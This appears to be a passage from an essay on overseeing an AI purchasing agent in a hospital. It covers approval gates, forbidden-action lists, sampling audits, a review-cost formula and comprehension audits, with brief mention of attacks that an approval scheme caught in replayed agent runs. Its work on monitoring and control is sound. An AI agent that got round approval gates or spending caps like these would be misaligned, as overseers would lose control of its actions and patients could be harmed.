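*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three strict requirements for undoing an agent's change. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the person responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A payment fails at least the second requirement, because the hospital can't take the money back without the supplier or the bank. A refund compensates for the payment but doesn't undo it, and it may arrive late or not at all. Restoring an old version can also do damage, for example by erasing work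 a colleague added after the agent's edit.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of action in a similar way. It rates drafting a memo as fully reversible and moving funds as irreversible. Creating sub-agents has its own label, "amplifying", because it multiplies what can go wrong.

Reversibility isn't enough by itself, though. A rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sends an act to a person if success is doubtful, the act is irreversible or the cost is over budget. Since the guide counts purchases as irreversible, Ms Okafor would have to approve every box of gloves. It would be better to allow small irreversible purchases without approval, up to a limit on the total. A person should still check a first order from a new supplier, even a small one, because the agent's past orders give little evidence about it. A person should also check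 any act that could hurt a patient, because patients have no say in how much risk the hospital takes.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, suggest a sensible order for the checks. The system first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Claude Code now has such a forbidden list. Its classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to send them must run the command personally or leave auto mode.

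Sorting actions into categories may improve which ones people are asked to approve without reducing how often they are asked. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see which actions their scheme would have held for approval. It would have held the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, while a rule requiring approval for every change would have held 18. The scheme caught the other 11 only because it treated website visits as possible leaks. It would also have interrupted harmless runs 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. People also disagree about the categories. When Sufi rated 148 tools with an AI system's help, only 75 ratings matched the scheme's labels, and most of the others were stricter.

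### Checking a sample

Suppose the agent places 300 small orders a month. Ms Okafor could glance at each for 30 seconds, or examine 30 of them for five minutes each. Either would take two and a half hours. The sample will miss most individual mistakes, but in five minutes she can phone the ward and ask whether anyone needed what the agent bought. She is also more likely to notice a fault that affects many orders, such as the agent reading an out-of-date stock list.

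The rarer the fault, the larger the sample she needs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, calculate that 9 random checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of cases are bad. If 5% are bad, the same chance takes 45 checks. By the same arithmetic, a fault in one order in 1,000 would take about 2,300, so sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters. It suits frequent acts whose mistakes do little harm or can be corrected, as in the last stage of Utah's acne pilot.

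Reviewing only some acts can also make sense when mistakes feed on each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the expected cost per act as

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa),

where a is the share of acts nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed act, and β measures how strongly one error leads to others. If β is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything when h is greater than c and otherwise nothing. If errors spread, the best policy can lie in between. In an illustration where h is a third of c, people should review about a fifth of the acts. At 80% of c, they should review nearly all of them. The formula assumes that a review removes all the harm, so these shares are too high for reviewers who miss most mistakes.

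### Whether the answerable person ends up knowing less

Someone who approves fewer acts may become less familiar with what the agent does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by looking only at its output, so they need to supervise it while it works. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers understood a new programming library less well when they learned it with AI help. A manager who no longer does the purchasing could similarly forget what a normal order looks like.

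This is a drawback, but clicking "approve" three hundred times doesn't teach anyone much either. The hospital could do more for Ms Okafor's knowledge by testing it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain it, without AI help, in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. The auditors judge what those people understood when they accepted the work, not what they have learned since. If the explanation is poor, anything that depends on the work has to wait until the people responsible understand it. Nobody is disciplined for failing, since people who feared for their jobs would have a reason to hide what they didn't know.

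A lighter version would suit the hospital. The auditor who questions Ms Okafor each month about her approvals could also ask about orders she never saw, including what the agent had checked and which limit would have stopped a bad one. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar exercise, in which reviewers reconstruct what happened in finished work and say where someone could have stepped in. They also suggest leaving some decisions to people to maintain their skills, so Ms Okafor might place one order in twenty herself.

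Bodkin and colleagues don't expect one person to understand every aspect of a research project, and they let different team members answer different questions. A team can still name one answerable person, who can bring in a colleague on a technical point. But Ms Okafor must know enough to tell when she needs the digital systems manager, and to notice if his answer doesn't address the question. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried their audits, so it is uncertain how much people would learn from them.

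### The pump purchase, redesigned

With these controls, the original purchase might go as follows.

| Step | Who answers | What they could say |
|---|---|---|
| The chief operating officer names Ms Okafor and lets her change the agent's limits and suspend it | Chief operating officer | Ms Okafor had training on how the agent fails and could stop it herself |
| Ms Okafor signs a mandate capped at $100,000 in any 30 days, and an equipment engineer signs its recall condition | Ms Okafor for the cap, the engineer for the condition | Why $100,000 covers normal demand, and which recall list the gate uses |
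| The digital systems manager tests the gate every month with a dummy order | Digital systems manager | When he last tried to exceed the cap, and that the gate refused |
| The agent proposes forty pumps for $180,000, and the gate holds the whole plan | Ms Okafor | The storeroom's own count showed a shortage of eight, so she approved ten and refused thirty |
| The supplier signs an offer with a batch number, and the gate blocks it because of the recall | A named employee of the supplier | Why recalled pumps were still in the catalogue |
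| The agent finds ten pumps from another batch, the engineer confirms that they are safe, and the gate pays | Ms Okafor for the purchase, the engineer for the safety check | Why the hospital needed them, and which notices the engineer read and when |
| An auditor asks Ms Okafor about a random sample of orders | Finance director | What the last few samples revealed, and what the hospital changed as a result |

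Ms Okafor makes one decision here instead of four. If it takes her ten minutes, it costs $10. That is less than the $24 the decision is worth at a 13.6% detection rate, but slightly more than the $9 it is worth at 5%. The hospital should therefore not ask her to make it after she has already answered dozens of other prompts that day.

She could still approve all forty pumps without looking at the storeroom count. The record would show that the count was on her screen, so she would have a poor excuse. If the screen had shown only the agent's own estimate, the digital systems manager would have to explain why the count was missing.

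The case is harder if a recall notice comes out an hour after the hospital pays for the second batch. Everyone listed in the table did their job, but a patient may already be connected to one of the pumps. Ms Okafor can tell the patient what the hospital checked and when, and the engineer can use the batch number to find the other nine pumps.
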